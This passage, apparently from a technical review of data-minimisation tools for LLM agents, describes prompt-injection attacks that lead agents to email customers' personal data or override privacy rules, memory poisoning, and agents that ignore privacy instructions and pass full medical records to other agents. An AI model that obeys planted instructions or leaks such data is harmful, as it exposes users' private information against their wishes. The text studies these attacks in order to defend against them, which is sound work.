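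Suppose Elena's minimiser reads the restaurant's web page before selecting her records. The page could include a claim that every guest must supply a medical history, which might lead the minimiser to classify her diabetes as essential. The restaurant would then no longer need to deceive the agent that talks to it, because that agent would already have the diagnosis and permission to share it. The decision would look ordinary to a developer who read the logs afterwards.

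Instructions embedded in the data cannot manipulate ToolMinimize's standard version, because it only applies fixed patterns. Its optional GPT-4o step may be vulnerable, because that model reads values that an agent could have copied from outside text. Li and Xu did not test this.

Most measurements concern agents without a minimiser. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues planted instructions in the data that a mock banking agent read, telling it to email the customer's details to an outsider. The attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average across six models and 16 tasks, and about 15% of the time for GPT-4o on 48 tasks. Most models refused to reveal passwords but gave away other personal details. Tasks that involved looking up data or authorising access were the most vulnerable, probably because they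 resemble what the attacker asks for. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so current rates may differ.

The researchers also tried four defences with GPT-4o. On the 16 tasks, a classifier that scans tool results for planted instructions stopped every attack, and so did repeating the user's request after each tool call. On the 48 tasks, no defence stopped every attack, and all four reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. A filter that limits the agent to the tools its task needs brought the attacks' success rate close to zero on both sets. It works on a similar principle to data minimisation, since an agent without an email tool cannot email anyone's data. Selecting records in advance would add to this protection, because these attacks can only reach data that the agent has seen.

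Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, come closer to testing an attack on a minimiser. Their system answers outsiders' questions from an organisation's private documents. In a simpler design, one model receives the documents, the privacy rules and the question together, so a malicious question can tell it to ignore the rules. *SD-RAG* splits the work between two steps:

redacted text = R(documents, rules)

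answer = A(redacted text, question)

The redacting model R does not receive the question, so the person asking cannot influence R. The answering model A receives the question and the redacted text, so it can reveal only what R left in. This design improved the privacy score by up to 58% over the alternatives the researchers tested.

Al Masoud and colleagues also state that, as a general rule, the prompt in such systems should not contain both unfiltered private data and unfiltered outside input if an untrusted party will receive the model's output. A minimiser that reads a shop's form alongside the user's records breaks this rule, because the shop receives the data the minimiser selects.

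*SD-RAG* assumes that the stored documents are safe, and considers this realistic for a small organisation where only trusted members can add to them. The redacting model reads these documents in full, so an instruction planted in one of them would reach it directly. The assumption does not hold for an assistant that handles email, because anyone can write to the user's inbox. *SD-RAG* therefore supports keeping a recipient's words away from the minimiser, but does not establish what happens when the private data itself contains planted instructions.

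Screening text for planted instructions helps only a little. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) reports that, in a test of a healthcare agent, screening rejected two of 20 attack scenarios involving data fields, both of which used generic wording about overriding instructions. Ten attacks through retrieved documents still succeeded. The paper recommends screening wherever untrusted text enters a prompt, including tool results, but only as one layer of protection. Abdelnabi and colleagues' language converter is stricter because it lets through only permitted fields and values. For tasks that suit the converter, a minimiser could read the converter's output instead of the original message.

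Planted text can also take effect later. Lahjouji and Colaco describe memory poisoning, in which someone uses a normal conversation to place content in an agent's long-term memory, and the agent retrieves and acts on it in a later task. A minimiser that checks this memory for the user's preferences could mistake an outsider's words for the user's. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend limiting which memories each task can use and recording where each memory came from.

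### Blocking, forwarding or asking

A minimiser can also crash, time out or receive data it cannot process, so the developer has to decide in advance what happens to the message in these cases. ToolMinimize offers three policies for this.

| Policy | What happens to the call | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block (the default) | ToolMinimize stops it and reports an error | The task may stop |
| Forward | The original call goes out, and the program records the incident | The recipient gets everything |
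| Ask | ToolMinimize flags the call for the user's confirmation | The user has to judge it |

Li and Xu describe these policies but do not compare them in tests. Blocking is the safest for privacy, but small failure rates add up over a long task. If the minimiser fails independently on 1% of calls, a task with ten calls has a 9.6% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Developers who see many stopped tasks may be tempted to switch to forwarding.

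Forwarding the original message when minimisation fails could do the most damage if the failure is a timeout. ToolMinimize is slowest on long messages, which can also contain more private details, so the program could send some of the most revealing messages without any protection.

Asking the user is a reasonable compromise if the assistant shows her exactly what it will send and waits for her answer before making the call. However, if it asks often, she may approve calls without reading them.

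A developer can set different policies for different calls when minimisation fails. The assistant could forward the call if it is going to software on the user's own device, ask before sending it to a familiar service, and block it if it might send health or financial data to an unknown company. If the call is a question to a remote model, the assistant can also use the local model's answer instead.

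None of these policies applies to an error that the minimiser doesn't detect. If it misses a diagnosis or invents an allergy, the program reports a successful rewrite and the message goes out.

### Routes that the minimiser does not cover

A minimiser protects only the data that passes through it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) identifies seven routes by which data can leave an agent's control: final answers, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs, and files the agents create. The main experiment measured three of these routes in 1,000 scenarios with five models from 2024.

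| Route | Runs with a leak, several agents working together |
|---|---|
| Final answers | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% |

Dividing the work among several agents lowered the share of final answers that leaked data from the single agent's 43.2%, but it exposed more data overall. Checking only the final answers would have missed the leak in 41.7% of all runs, or about 60% of the runs that had one. In one case, a scheduling agent's appointment confirmation leaked nothing, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

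These figures use a strict definition of leakage. El Yagoubi and colleagues count unnecessary private data in a message between two agents even if both belong to the same system and the message never leaves the trusted side. The message becomes a disclosure in the ordinary sense if another company runs the second agent or an outsider can read the memory or logs. The researchers justify the stricter definition by noting that every extra copy gives an attacker another place to find the data.

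*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) compares attacks that extract data from memory with attacks through other routes, such as tool calls and tool results that repeat what the agent sent. Attacks on memory succeeded almost every time. The other routes leaked often but usually revealed only part of the data, and the amount varied with the route and the model's provider. A minimiser that filters outgoing messages but lets the agent store full records therefore leaves those records open to the attacks that succeeded most often.

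Logs can also undo minimisation. ToolMinimize scores and logs every tool call before rewriting it, so developers have a record even when rewriting is off. If such a log contains the original values, it collects in one place the details that the minimiser kept from each recipient. It should stay on the trusted side, and developers should minimise logs before sending them to an outside monitoring service.

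Attachments need their own check because a text filter would not stop image leaks like those in the MPCI-Bench tests. ToolMinimize does not yet detect private data in images, and Li and Xu list this as future work.

The best-tested remedy for these routes is to apply the minimiser to messages between agents as well as to tool calls. In 15 simulated handoffs between agents, ToolMinimize reduced the average cost score from 12.60 to zero, and every message kept what the task needed, according to the researchers' labels. The test is small, and the true reduction may be smaller because the score depends on the same detector that decides what to remove. Privacy instructions are a weaker substitute, since El Yagoubi and colleagues note that agents often disregard them when coordinating with each other.
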